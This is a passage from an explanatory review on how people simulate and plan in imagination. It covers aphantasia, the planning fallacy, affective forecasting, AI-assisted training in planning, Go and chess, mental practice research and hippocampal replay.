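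People with aphantasia do surprisingly well at spatial reasoning. In mental rotation tasks, people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. According to the review, people with aphantasia were as accurate as other people in some studies and more accurate in others, though they often took longer. Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, for example to say whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as other people, but slower on every kind of question except those about spatial layout.

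People with aphantasia may solve visual problems by other means, such as logic and rules. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) summarizes earlier work in which they were more likely than other people to say they had solved a rotation problem this way. Or they may simulate what things look like without experiencing it. Speed and colleagues tested this second possibility with 30 people who had aphantasia and 29 who didn't.

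Participants decided as fast as they could whether one thing was part of another, such as a nose and a face. In one version, the wrong pairs were unrelated, like "apple" and "cloud", so people could answer by sensing whether the words went together. In the other, the wrong pairs were related, like "banana" and "chimpanzee", so people had to draw on what they knew about the object itself. Everyone was slower in this version, but people with aphantasia were no slower than the rest. Visual properties also predicted how fast both groups responded. For instance, people were faster when the part was one that other volunteers had seen in their first mental picture of the object.

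Speed and colleagues concluded that people with aphantasia can simulate without voluntary imagery, but the evidence is still mixed. Each person did only one version of the task, so only some of the 30 did the harder one, and the study could have missed a moderate difference. Experiments that show a different image to each eye have found no sign of unconscious imagery in aphantasia. Understanding a word is also very different from planning a route, so the findings may not apply to planning.

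Compensation is easier to see in daily life. Students interviewed for *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025) described making detailed lists, putting experiences into words and relying on notes and other aids. They were all at college, so the sample may be missing people who hadn't learned to compensate.

### Planning without pictures

People with aphantasia, who lack vivid mental images, and people with hippocampal damage both describe their past and future in little detail. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024) notes that, unlike people with hippocampal damage, people with aphantasia seem to have no trouble retrieving spatial information, such as how a place is laid out.

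In the errands example from the start, vivid imagery means picturing the door of the parcel office. Constructing a scene means placing the office, the shop and the road in one layout. Simulating consequences means working out that if you shop first, the office will be closed when you get there. You can do this just by knowing that shopping takes forty minutes and the office shuts in thirty.

*Episodic representation* (Andonovski, 2022) gives an example of an internal model that keeps only the relative positions of things. The model is a row of circles standing for buildings on the road from the White House to the Capitol. The Old Post Office is between them, so anyone who consults the model can tell that they will pass it on the way. A list of names in the right order would give the same answer.

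Normal planning in people with aphantasia would show that planning doesn't require mental pictures, but people who do plan in pictures could still be limited by them. People with aphantasia may compensate by using another method. Similarly, people who are bad at mental arithmetic may do their accounts perfectly well on paper, but anyone who does accounts in their head is still limited by how well they can add.

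A moderate loss of speed would also go undetected in most planning tasks, because speed has little effect on planning depth when each step offers many options. If aphantasia slowed every simulated step as it seems to slow mental rotation, a study of a few dozen people could easily find no difference. A better test would use harder problems with strict time limits, ideally in a game such as 4-in-a-row with the board hidden, so that players had to keep the position in mind.

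Imagery may matter most when a plan depends on fine visual detail. Speed and colleagues mention one person with aphantasia who did as well as others on a visual memory task except when it required high precision. Checking whether a sofa will fit around the corner of a staircase may be a similar problem. If so, the severe limit on imagining moving objects would affect such plans far more than errands, budgets or schedules, which people can work out in words and numbers.

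## How wrong are people's plans, and how much can training correct them?

People often expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know they finished similar tasks late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Promoters of large projects may give low estimates to win approval. But as *Backward planning* notes, people also underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take, including many where they have nobody to persuade.

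### Why people finish later than they expect

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honors theses. Each student gave a best estimate, an estimate assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and an estimate assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
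|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since students who predicted a later date usually finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

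Other students predicted when they would finish tasks they planned to do that week. School projects took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and tasks such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. On average, the students were 74% sure that they would finish their school projects on time, but only 37% did. Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the researchers would check their predictions. This made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

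To find out how people make such predictions, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud about an upcoming project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts described the plan, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% about problems with past projects.

Suppose a project has ten steps, and each takes one day nine times out of ten but six days if something goes wrong. Someone who imagines every step going as it usually does will predict ten days. But each step takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 days on average, so the project takes 15 days on average. The chance that all ten steps go smoothly is only about 35%. Each problem is unlikely on its own, and people tend to ignore unlikely outcomes, as they did in the spaceship experiment.

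The recordings don't prove that this is how the error arises. Students who finished on time were no more likely to have mentioned past experience than those who finished late, but so few mentioned it that a link would have been hard to detect.

An experiment with 123 students who had one or two weeks to do a computer assignment provides better evidence. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described a plausible way they could end up finishing then.

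| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled the past and imagined it repeating | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made no reliable difference. Imagining a future that resembled the past removed the optimism, but the predictions were still wrong by about as much, because they were now as likely to be too late as too early. That would help someone adding up predictions for many tasks, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it would help less with planning a single task.

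The assignment took only about an hour, so the students were mostly wrong about when they would do it, not how long it would take. The earlier group's deadlines correlated strongly with when they finished their projects (0.82), but only weakly with when they expected to finish (0.23). The students' internal models may have been least accurate about their own habits.

People are less optimistic about other people's plans than about their own. In the last of the five studies, observers overestimated how long other students would take. A Colby College article on the planning fallacy describes an experiment in which people considered more possible setbacks when they pictured a task in the third person, as if watching someone else do it.

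### Asking how long similar projects took

People can also predict how long a project will take by looking at how long similar projects took, which is called reference-class forecasting. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends ignoring everything that seems special about the new project, and preferably asking an experienced outsider. If most kitchen renovations on a street took more than three months, a homeowner should expect the same, even if the builder's schedule looks convincing.

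A forecast of this kind avoids the errors of simulation, but it depends on choosing the right comparison. On average, the students with the computer assignment remembered finishing similar work 1.3 days before the deadline but finished this assignment almost four days before it. If they had assumed they would follow their usual pattern, their predictions would have been about two and a half days too late on average. The students who predicted without any help were too optimistic by only 1.3 days.

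The method also ignores what people know about their own case, and that knowledge was useful in the thesis study. A crude way to use both kinds of information is to multiply a person's own estimate by the usual overrun. The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they had predicted, so a later student who predicts 20 days should allow about 33, and one who predicts 50 should allow about 82. This works only if someone has kept a record of past predictions.

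Discussing a plan with others can make people's forecasts worse. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which people made more optimistic estimates in groups, where they tended to think about things like their own skill and their teammates' apparent ability. The researchers suggested collecting people's forecasts separately and combining them.

### Predicting how an outcome will feel

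A plan can go exactly as imagined and still disappoint. People often judge how good a future would be by imagining it and noticing how they feel.

People usually imagine future events incompletely. Someone thinking about a night at the theater pictures the stage but not the search for a parking space. Someone thinking about winning the lottery pictures the first day and not the three-hundredth, by which time they would be used to the money. People also tend to base what they imagine on unusual memories, such as the worst time they missed a train. Their present state also affects their predictions, so hungry people wrongly expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next day. As a result, people tend to expect good events to be better, and bad events worse, than they turn out to be.

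These errors don't always lead to bad choices. In Smithsonian Magazine's interview *Daniel Gilbert*, Gilbert, a leading researcher on them, said that people correctly prefer a weekend in Paris to gallbladder surgery. But they misjudge how good or bad each will be, and for how long. This matters when people have to give something up to get an outcome. If someone expects a promotion to improve their life by 10 points when it will improve it by only 3, they may accept extra work that makes their life worse by 5.

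Some of the measured error may come from how researchers ask about feelings. Levine, Lench and colleagues (*Accuracy and Artifact*, 2012) point out that in a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, they report how happy they are in general, with no mention of the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to mean how happy they will be about the event.

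They tested this on 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. The students' predictions were almost identical whether they were asked how they would feel in general or how they would feel about the result. After the election, those who reported their feelings in general had overestimated its effect on them. Among those asked how they felt about Obama's victory, however, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. In a separate study, at least three-quarters of the people who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

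Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies. When people reported their general feelings some time after an event, they had overestimated its effect by 0.80 standard deviations, a large error. When they reported their feelings about the event itself, also after a delay, the overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations and not reliably different from zero. *Accuracy and artifact* was later corrected, which is a reason not to rely too much on the exact figures. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim and misclassified some they included.

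Even if Levine and colleagues are right, how someone will feel in general is often the question that matters for a plan. Someone who moves to another city for a job will spend most of their time there thinking about other things. If they moved to be happier from day to day, correctly predicting how they would feel when thinking about the job is little help.

A more complete simulation seems to help somewhat. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which sports fans overestimated the emotional effect of a game less if they had first written down how they would spend the following days. Gilbert said in the interview that nobody had found a method that reliably turns bad forecasters into good ones. He suggested looking at how people who have already experienced the outcome feel, which is a form of reference-class forecasting.

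### A tutor that corrects how people plan

Training could improve people's plans by teaching them a better strategy for choosing what to simulate, by giving them better knowledge, or by increasing how much they can simulate. Only the last would show directly that imagination itself had limited their planning.

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Callaway, Jain and colleagues tried to teach people planning strategies. They used a version of the spider's web in which people pay $1 of play money for each value they reveal. The first step gains or loses $2 or $4, the second $4 or $8, and the last $24 or $48.

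Callaway and colleagues first calculated the value of every click a person could make at every stage of planning. Suppose someone is choosing between two routes and knows nothing about either. If they reveal the last spot on one route, half the time they will find a gain, which averages $36, and take that route. Otherwise they will take the other route, which is worth nothing on average. The click is therefore worth 0.5 × 36 − 1 = $17. Revealing a first spot instead is worth only 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. The best strategy in this web is to look at the ends of the routes first. A person who finds a gain of $48 there should take that route immediately, without checking the spots along the way.

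The tutor uses these values to give feedback after each click:

1. Compare the value of the learner's click with the value of the best click available, assuming that the learner plans perfectly from then on.
2. If the learner's click was worse, make the learner wait. The wait gets longer as the difference grows, and moving the spider without any planning means waiting 42 seconds.
3. Highlight the spots that the learner should have revealed, or explain that it was time to stop.

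A wasted click leads to a wait of only a few seconds, because the learner can still plan well afterwards.

After ten practice rounds, people took a test without feedback. In the scores below, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Practiced with the tutor | Practiced without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 77.0 |
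| Five-step flight planning | 74.6 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip by looking up hotel prices | 52.2 | 43.9 |

Another group received feedback only on which way they moved the spider. In the first three tests, they did no better than people who had practiced without feedback.

In the first test, people trained by the tutor began by looking at the end of a route in 98% of rounds, compared with 66% for those who had practiced without feedback. This difference accounted for the whole improvement, so the improvement came from a better strategy rather than from thinking harder.

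People used the strategy much less in the road trip task, although it would have worked well there. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities. Almost everyone trained by the tutor had learned to start at the end, but they looked up an airport city first on only 46% of trips, compared with 39% for people who had practiced without feedback. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer to real life, because doing both tasks in one online session made the connection easier to see. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a web where it had no particular advantage, so they seem not to have learned when to apply it.

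Callaway and colleagues also built a tutor for a web where all steps had equally large values, as in the first clicking experiment. People scored 77.2 with the tutor and 59.0 without feedback. The 59.0 is well below the 84% from that first experiment, but it also counts mistakes about how much to plan.

### What Go and chess players learned from machines

Professional players of the board game Go have strong reasons to improve and years of practice, so we might expect them to have little left to gain. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move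 reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move KataGo could find.

The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. A typical move then lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less than before. If these gains added up over the 30 moves per player that Shin and colleagues studied, they would raise a player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

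Players also began to depart earlier from sequences that professionals had played before. The first new move in a game was about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, and about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

Players could have achieved this by memorizing the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues found several signs that they did more than that:

- Moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too.
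- Play improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that no professional game in the data had followed before.
- Players responded better when an opponent had just made a move that KataGo would not have chosen, which takes the game away from any memorized sequence.

A comparison of two periods can't prove that the programs caused the change, but a sudden improvement after 66 years of little change is hard to explain otherwise. The players' brains presumably had no more capacity in 2018 than in 2015, so most of the gain must have come from better knowledge, better strategy or both. This means that the best players had been well below the level that people could reach.

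In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to transfer knowledge to people more directly. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for patterns in its network's activity that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept it only if training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept helped that version choose better moves in new positions, and if the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

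The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes an experiment with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while another barely improved, from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

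Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Only four players took part. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

One of the puzzles shows how knowledge can change what a player simulates. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan also put the bishop there, but first used it to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king. White could then give up the queen four moves later for two less valuable pieces and a better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. A player who stops considering any line that loses the queen would miss this plan, however many moves ahead they could look.

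### Moving simulation out of the head

None of this training clearly increased people's capacity to simulate. In the spider's web task, people read values off a screen, so the tutor didn't need to improve their imagination. People planned more deeply after practicing 4-in-a-row, but this may have come from recognizing patterns faster. It would be clearer evidence of increased capacity if people learned to imagine two falling balls without the usual one-second delay.

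Researchers can also look for a capacity limit by giving people an aid that does part of the task for them. A large improvement suggests that this part was limiting their performance. Seeing the chessboard, which reduces the load on memory, helped top grandmasters only a little compared with playing blindfold. Keeping two falling balls in view helped people much more, because they no longer had to imagine the motion.

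A diagram can replace imagined motion with a fixed shape. Suppose two people start 60 meters apart in a corridor and walk towards each other, one at 1.5 meters per second and the other at 1 meter per second. It is hard to imagine both walking at once. On a graph with time along the bottom and position up the side, each walker's path is a straight line, and the lines cross after 24 seconds, 36 meters from where the faster walker started. But if the walkers keep adjusting to each other, someone has to work out their paths before drawing them.

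Writing a plan down also helps, because the planner can examine each step without forgetting the others. But it doesn't correct optimistic time estimates. The schedule for the ten-step project would still show ten days unless the planner added time for problems, and a list of what went wrong in past projects would help more with that than a neater chart.

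## How much do people learn from deliberate imagined practice?

A gymnast who runs through a routine in their head before a competition gets no new information, unlike the people who learned from the spider's web tutor and the Go programs. This is an example of mental practice, psychologists' term for deliberately and repeatedly rehearsing a task in imagination without making the movements. Most of the research concerns sports and other physical skills, where improvement is easy to measure.

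In a typical experiment, everyone first takes a test, such as shooting basketballs. One group then practices physically, a second imagines practicing, a third does some of each, and a fourth doesn't practice. Afterwards, everyone takes the test again.

### Imagined practice compared with none

Many of these experiments are small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. To put a basketball study and a golf study on the same scale, they convert each result into an effect size:

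(average score after mental practice − average score after no practice) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

In *The Effects of Mental Practice on Motor Skill Learning and Performance*, Feltz and Landers (1983) combined 60 studies and found that mental practice improved performance by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If basketball players' scores had a standard deviation of 10 baskets, mental practice would add an average of 4.8 baskets. An average player who practiced mentally would then score higher than about 68% of players who hadn't practiced.

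Later reviews found similar averages. *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance?* (Driskell, Copper and Moran, 1994) covered many kinds of task, and *Does mental practice still enhance performance?* (Toth, McNeill and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with studies from 1995 to 2018. Most participants in the studies combined in *Physical practice, mental practice or both* (Jiménez-Diaz, Chaves-Castro and colleagues, 2023) were new to the skill, while *The Effects of Imagery Practice on Athletes' Performance* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) included only athletes.

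| Review | Studies | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Feltz and Landers | 60 | 0.48 |
| Driskell and colleagues | 35 | 0.53 |
| Toth and colleagues | 37 | 0.42 |
| Jiménez-Diaz and colleagues | 27 | 0.51 |
| Liu and colleagues | 86 | 0.50 |

These averages are probably too high because of publication bias: studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect of mental practice is 0.25, and every study has 20 people in each group. With groups of that size, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.64. If journals published only significant positive results, every published study would report at least two and a half times the true benefit.

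When Toth and colleagues allowed for publication bias, they found a correlation of 0.131 between mental practice and performance, which converts to an effect size of 0.26. An average player who had practiced mentally would then be ahead of about 60% of those who hadn't, instead of 68%.

An older review supports the lower figure. Feltz, Landers and Becker (1988), in *A Revised Meta-analysis of the Mental Practice Literature on Motor Skill Learning*, searched for published and unpublished studies. They found that people improved by 0.47 standard deviations after mental practice, and took this to confirm the 0.48 from 1983. But people who didn't practice also improved, by 0.22, so the difference is only 0.25. They may have improved because the first test gave them some practice.

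Liu and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, although one test suggested that it couldn't explain the whole effect. They rated the evidence as low quality. More than 80% of the studies they reviewed didn't mention blinding, so some of the benefit could come from athletes or assessors expecting an improvement. In medicine, there may be no benefit. *Stroke Neurorehabilitation and the Role of Motor Imagery Training* combined 11 trials in which stroke patients added mental practice to their usual therapy. The effect on one test of arm function fell from 0.25 to 0.08 after correction for publication bias and was no longer reliably different from zero.

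The benefit also depends on the task. *Does Motor Imagery Training Improve Service Performance in Tennis Players?* found a large effect on the accuracy of serves (0.99), a small and unreliable one on their speed (0.25), and almost none on the accuracy of returns (0.04), though only two studies measured returns. This may be because players can imagine their own serve fairly well but not an opponent's.

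Liu and colleagues recommend about ten minutes of mental practice three times a week for a hundred days. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from comparing different studies. They estimated a larger effect for 45-minute sessions than for ten-minute ones, but the 45-minute estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

### Imagined practice compared with the real thing

People learn much more from physical practice than from mental practice. In the review by Feltz, Landers and Becker, people improved by 0.79 standard deviations with physical practice and 0.22 with no practice, so physical practice added 0.57. Mental practice added 0.25, about 44% as much. The gap was wider in the review by Jiménez-Diaz and colleagues, where physical practice beat no practice by 1.78 and mental practice by 0.51. Few of the studies in that second review tested people again later, so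 it is unclear how well either kind of learning lasts.

Reviewers disagree about whether mixing imagined and physical practice is better than spending all the time on physical practice. Frank, Kraeutner and colleagues (2023) say in *Learning motor actions via imagery* that it is. Jiménez-Diaz and colleagues found no difference, and Feltz, Landers and Becker found that people who mixed the two improved 22% less than people who only practiced physically.

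The ratio of physical to imagined practice may matter. Feltz, Landers and Becker describe an experiment by Oxendine in which people divided eight practice trials between the two. On a task that involved staying on a target, they scored 4.37 after eight physical trials, 4.43 after six physical and two imagined trials, and 2.94 after two physical and six imagined trials. The ratio made no difference on the other two tasks. Even if mixing the two methods has no special advantage, imagined practice can replace some physical practice when physical practice is tiring, expensive or dangerous.

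### Why imagined practice can't reveal a learner's own mistakes

In *Learning through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo use a golf swing to explain how imagined practice differs from real practice. When a golfer imagines a swing, the ball's path is determined by the golfer's internal model rather than by actual physics.

Suppose a golfer's model predicts that putts finish 30 centimeters further left than they really do. The golfer imagines a stroke and sees the ball drop into the hole. With the same stroke, a real ball would miss by 30 centimeters to the right. To correct the model, the golfer needs to know the difference between the result and the prediction:

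- Real putt: actual result − predicted result = 30 centimeters
- Imagined putt: predicted result − predicted result = 0

A golfer who imagined a hundred putts would see them all go in, and so would miss a problem that a few real putts would reveal. Machines that practice inside a learned model have the same difficulty.

Imagined practice could still help the golfer remember the order of the movements or decide what to pay attention to. Frank and colleagues argue that people mainly use it to organize what they expect to see and feel during an action. In an experiment they describe, people either responded to a series of cues or only imagined responding. Some of the cues followed a repeating sequence. Both groups learned to respond faster to the repeating sequence than to random cues, by about the same amount, but those who had physically responded were faster on both. Imagined practice seems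 to have taught people the sequence as well as physical practice did, without making their movements faster in general. But the experimenters supplied the cues, so people didn't learn the sequence from imagination alone.

If Frank and colleagues are right, complete beginners should gain little, because they don't yet know how a movement feels or what it leads to. They report that in earlier work, novices who imagined golf putting developed a more expert-like mental picture of how the stroke fits together, but didn't necessarily putt better. Other evidence fits the prediction less well. Feltz and Landers found no significant difference between how much novices and experienced performers gained, and the mostly inexperienced people in the review by Jiménez-Diaz and colleagues still benefited. Those people may have drawn on similar skills, since nearly all adults have hit or thrown a ball.

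### Learning from imagined rewards

Imagining something can also change how much people want it. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 49 people, after excluding one who fell asleep in the brain scanner. Each participant listed people they knew, and the researchers picked six the participant felt roughly neutral about.

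On each of 96 trials, participants chose between two of these acquaintances, trying to pick the one they would imagine in a more pleasant scene. They then had eight seconds to imagine a scene supplied by the researchers, and rated how pleasant it was. The acquaintance might wish them a happy birthday in a pleasant scene, or return their bicycle broken in an unpleasant one. Two of the acquaintances appeared in pleasant scenes 80% of the time and two others 30% of the time. The last two never appeared, so the researchers could use them to account for changes in liking unrelated to the task.

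Participants came to prefer the acquaintances with more pleasant scenes, and said they liked them more than before. Their liking for the acquaintances with fewer pleasant scenes didn't fall, perhaps because participants imagined those scenes less vividly, or because repeatedly imagining someone makes that person more likable in general.

Dabas and colleagues explained the choices with a standard formula for learning from real rewards:

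new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better the event was than expected. Each acquaintance's value starts at 0.5, and a scene counts as 1 if the participant finds it pleasant and 0 if not. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2. After one pleasant scene with Sally, the prediction error is 0.5 and her value rises to 0.6. After a second, the error is 0.4, because the participant now expects more of her, and her value rises to 0.68. If she then breaks the bicycle, the error is −0.68 and her value drops to about 0.54.

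This formula described the choices of 32 of the 49 people better than any of the four alternatives, including one in which people simply repeat their previous choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to unexpected real rewards, also rose and fell with the calculated prediction errors.

People can be surprised by their own imagination, but part of the surprise in this experiment came from not knowing which scene they would get. Dabas and colleagues argue that people learned from imagining the scenes and not just from reading them. For example, a response lasting the whole eight seconds of imagining fitted the activity in the striatum better than a brief response to the text did. A comparison with a group that only read the scenes would have tested this more directly.

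Imagining something without a script can also surprise people. Someone who vaguely thinks they dislike parties may imagine a particular party in detail and find that they would enjoy it. The general impression and the detailed scene draw on different memories, so they can conflict.

The participants correctly learned which names the researchers had paired with pleasant scenes, which was outside information, but they learned nothing about what Sally is like. If the researchers had given Sally's scenes to Harry, the participants would presumably have come to like Harry more instead. Their attitude toward Sally therefore changed without any new evidence about her to justify it.

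A change of attitude can still be useful. CU Boulder's *Your brain on imagination* suggests that imagining a good time with a coworker might ease tension at work, and someone who feels friendlier may well get a friendlier response. But Dabas and colleagues warn that people with anxiety or depression may prolong their problems by imagining bad events without getting feedback that would correct their expectations. Someone who dreads a phone call can imagine it going badly twenty times without learning that the other person would have been kind.

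### How thinking can produce new knowledge

Imagination can also teach people true things they didn't already know. Suppose two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, are filled with water to the same level and tilted at the same rate. Aronowitz and Lombrozo report that people often misjudge which will spill first, but often get it right if they close their eyes, imagine holding the glasses and tilt their hands until the water would spill.

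The wide glass spills first. If the water covers the bottom throughout, it reaches the rim when

tangent of the tilt angle = distance from water to rim ÷ half the width of the glass.

With the water 3 centimeters below the rim, a glass 8 centimeters wide spills when tilted about 37 degrees, and one 4 centimeters wide spills at about 56 degrees. People who get the answer by imagining don't need to calculate the angles. They have poured a lot of drinks, and their motor system can predict what will happen even if they can't explain why.

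Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, calls this "learning by thinking". It seems paradoxical, because the person gains knowledge without receiving any information. She argues that they already had the information, but not in a form they could use to answer the question. She compares this with rewriting a Roman numeral in ordinary digits, which makes it easier to see whether the number is even. A mind with unlimited time and memory could work out every consequence of a fact on first learning it, but people can't, so they work out the consequences when they need them, as with the errands at the start.

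Aronowitz and Lombrozo add that people usually can't tell which parts of their knowledge produced the answer. Someone who has imagined tilting the glasses may not know whether the width or the amount of water made the difference. They can test this by imagining the glasses again with different widths or more water, and turn a hunch into a rule they can explain.

### Thought experiments that succeed and fail

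Galileo used a thought experiment to challenge the idea that heavier bodies naturally fall faster. Suppose a heavy stone falls at a speed of 8 and a light one at 4, and someone ties them together. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. It can't do both, so weight alone can't determine how fast things fall.

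Galileo reached this conclusion without a new measurement, because what people believed already contained the contradiction. The argument doesn't rule out other influences on speed, such as air. A stone tied to a parachute is heavier than the stone alone but falls more slowly. Without air, all bodies fall at the same rate, but the contradiction alone doesn't prove that.

A simulation can feel just as convincing when it is wrong. If someone running at 3 meters per second lets go of a ball at a height of 1.2 meters, the ball keeps moving forward as it falls. It takes about half a second to land, so it travels about 1.5 meters forward and lands beside the runner. Yet it is easy to picture the ball dropping straight down and landing behind the runner.

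A different thought experiment might reveal the mistake. Most people would expect a ball dropped on a smoothly moving train to land at the passenger's feet, even though the train, like the runner, is moving forward. Lombrozo describes a study in which some thought experiments drew out correct intuitions about motion and others the mistaken idea that a moving object carries a force that keeps it going. Many participants gave inconsistent answers, and they were less likely to make the mistake afterwards.

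People can therefore correct an internal model by thinking when two parts of it disagree. If the golfer imagines every putt going in, nothing reveals a conflict. Even when people notice one, they may not know which intuition to trust. Someone unsure whether the runner is like the train passenger could find out by running across a field and dropping a ball.

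## What does the brain rehearse during rest and sleep, and does it help?

Mental practice takes deliberate effort, but the brain also goes over past experience without trying, during sleep and quiet moments in the day. Neuroscientists first saw this in rats by recording from place cells, nerve cells in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, so a researcher who knows each cell's spot can tell from the firing where the rat is.

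In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time in rats as they explored a platform and as they slept before and afterwards. Cells that had fired together on the platform tended to fire together in the sleep that followed, but not in the sleep before. Lee and Wilson later found that cells in sleeping rats fired in the same order as they had during whole runs along a track. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) review this research in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*. These repeated sequences, called replays, typically last 100 to 300 milliseconds and run about 20 times faster than the original experience. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, replay is closer to natural speed.

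Rats also replay while awake, when they stop to eat, groom or choose a path. The sequence can run forward or backward. Most place cells on a track respond to only one direction of travel, so a backward replay produces a firing pattern that never occurs while the rat is running. Replay can also cover places far from the rat, including other enclosures, and may join familiar stretches into paths the rat has never taken.

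In one experiment, rats that more often reactivated the locations of hidden food found the food more efficiently, but that could be because rats that remember well also replay more. Stronger evidence comes from altering sharp-wave ripples, the bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* reports that disrupting ripples can worsen animals' performance and prolonging them can improve it. But disrupting a ripple affects everything that happens in it, not just replay. In *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Pfeiffer (2018) notes that some replay may be an incidental product of how the cells are connected.

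### How researchers detect replay

To find replay in a rat, researchers usually do the following:

1. Record where each place cell fires as the rat runs along a track.
2. While the rat rests, look for brief bursts of activity.
3. Divide each burst into slices of about 10 milliseconds, and calculate from the firing in each slice how likely the rat's brain is to be representing each position on the track.
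4. Find the steady movement along the track that best fits these positions.
5. Shuffle the data at least 100 times, for example by swapping which cell has which spot, and check whether the real burst fits a steady movement better than the shuffled ones do.

The shuffling matters because random firing sometimes looks like a path. If researchers test 1,000 bursts and accept any that looks more like a path than 95% of its shuffled versions, about 50 will pass by chance. Some shuffling methods make this worse by scattering one cell's firing across several cells. A real cell tends to fire several times in a row, so the shuffled data look less orderly than ordinary brain activity, and too many bursts pass. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest accepting only replays that pass several kinds of shuffle.

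Researchers can rarely record single cells in people, so they mostly use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They show a person pictures, say of a face, a house, a shoe and a tree, and train a program to recognize the magnetic pattern for each one. The person then learns an order for the pictures. While the person rests or plans, the program estimates at each moment how strongly the brain activity matches each picture's pattern. If the house pattern tends to follow the face pattern after 50 milliseconds, and the shoe pattern follows the house pattern after another 50, the researchers take this as replay. They compare the result with what they would get if the pictures belonged in a different order. The lags of 40 to 200 milliseconds that Kuperwajs and colleagues report come from such measurements.

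The program learns from brain activity recorded while people look at pictures, but remembering a house may produce a different pattern from seeing one. Brain activity at rest also rises and falls about ten times a second, which can create a false rhythm in the middle of the range where researchers look for replay. And because the method averages over long stretches of recording, it can show that one pattern tends to follow another, but not when replays happened or how many there were.

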